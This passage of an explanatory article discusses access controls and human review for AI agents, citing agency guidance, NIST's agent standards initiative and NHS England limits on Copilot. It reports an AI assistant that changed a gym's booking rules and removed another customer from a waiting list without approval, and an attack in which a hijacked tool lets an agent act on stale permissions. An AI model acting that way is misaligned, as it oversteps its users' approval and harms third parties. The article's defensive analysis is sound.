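| Make agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person | Stop when a required field is missing | Whether the model notices that it is uncertain |
| Give agents no way to alter their logs | Block all writing to the log | Whether anyone reads it |

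The first recommendation addresses the weakness the surveys describe. In the agencies' example, the software checks a customer-support agent's permissions only at start-up. When an attacker takes over one of the agent's tools, the agent keeps relying on the old approval and performs account operations that should have required a new check. The same design would let Dr Berg's agent keep reading Amina's notes after an administrator removed him from the list.

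The agencies also suggest having a second agent compare new tasks with the policy before the first agent starts them, which adds another model's judgement to the process. They give no measurements of how much any of these steps reduces leaks. They acknowledge that current evaluations of agents only partly capture real conditions, and advise organisations to start with limited access and value reversibility over efficiency.

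An Australian case from August shows why reversibility matters. An AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the assistant couldn't undo it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited the case as an example of an agent reaching its goal in an unintended way, and recommended that a person review and approve agents' actions. The gym could have prevented the early bookings more directly by having its server reject them, whoever sent the request.

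Detailed technical standards for agents are still at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the standard vocabulary for attribute-based access control, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes two accompanying consultations, one on agent security and one on agent identity and authorisation. The law firm Pillsbury says the second could lead to a demonstration of how existing access-management standards apply to agents that work across databases and other systems. The initiative is not binding, but Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence regulators and government purchasing.

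Health authorities can be more specific. NHS England states that Microsoft 365 is not deployed as a clinical system and that Copilot agents should not access patient record or triage systems, even where a connection is technically possible. An NHS clinic could enforce this by never connecting Copilot to the charts, so it would not have to decide which individual records Copilot may access. Dr Lind would then have to write her summary without Copilot.

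The rule is harder to apply to data outside the patient's chart. Doctors discuss patients by email, and personnel files are often stored in the same Microsoft 365 system that Copilot searches. NHS England therefore also asks organisations to limit access to personal data in that system to the people who need it, so the clinic still depends on its access lists and on whoever keeps them up to date.
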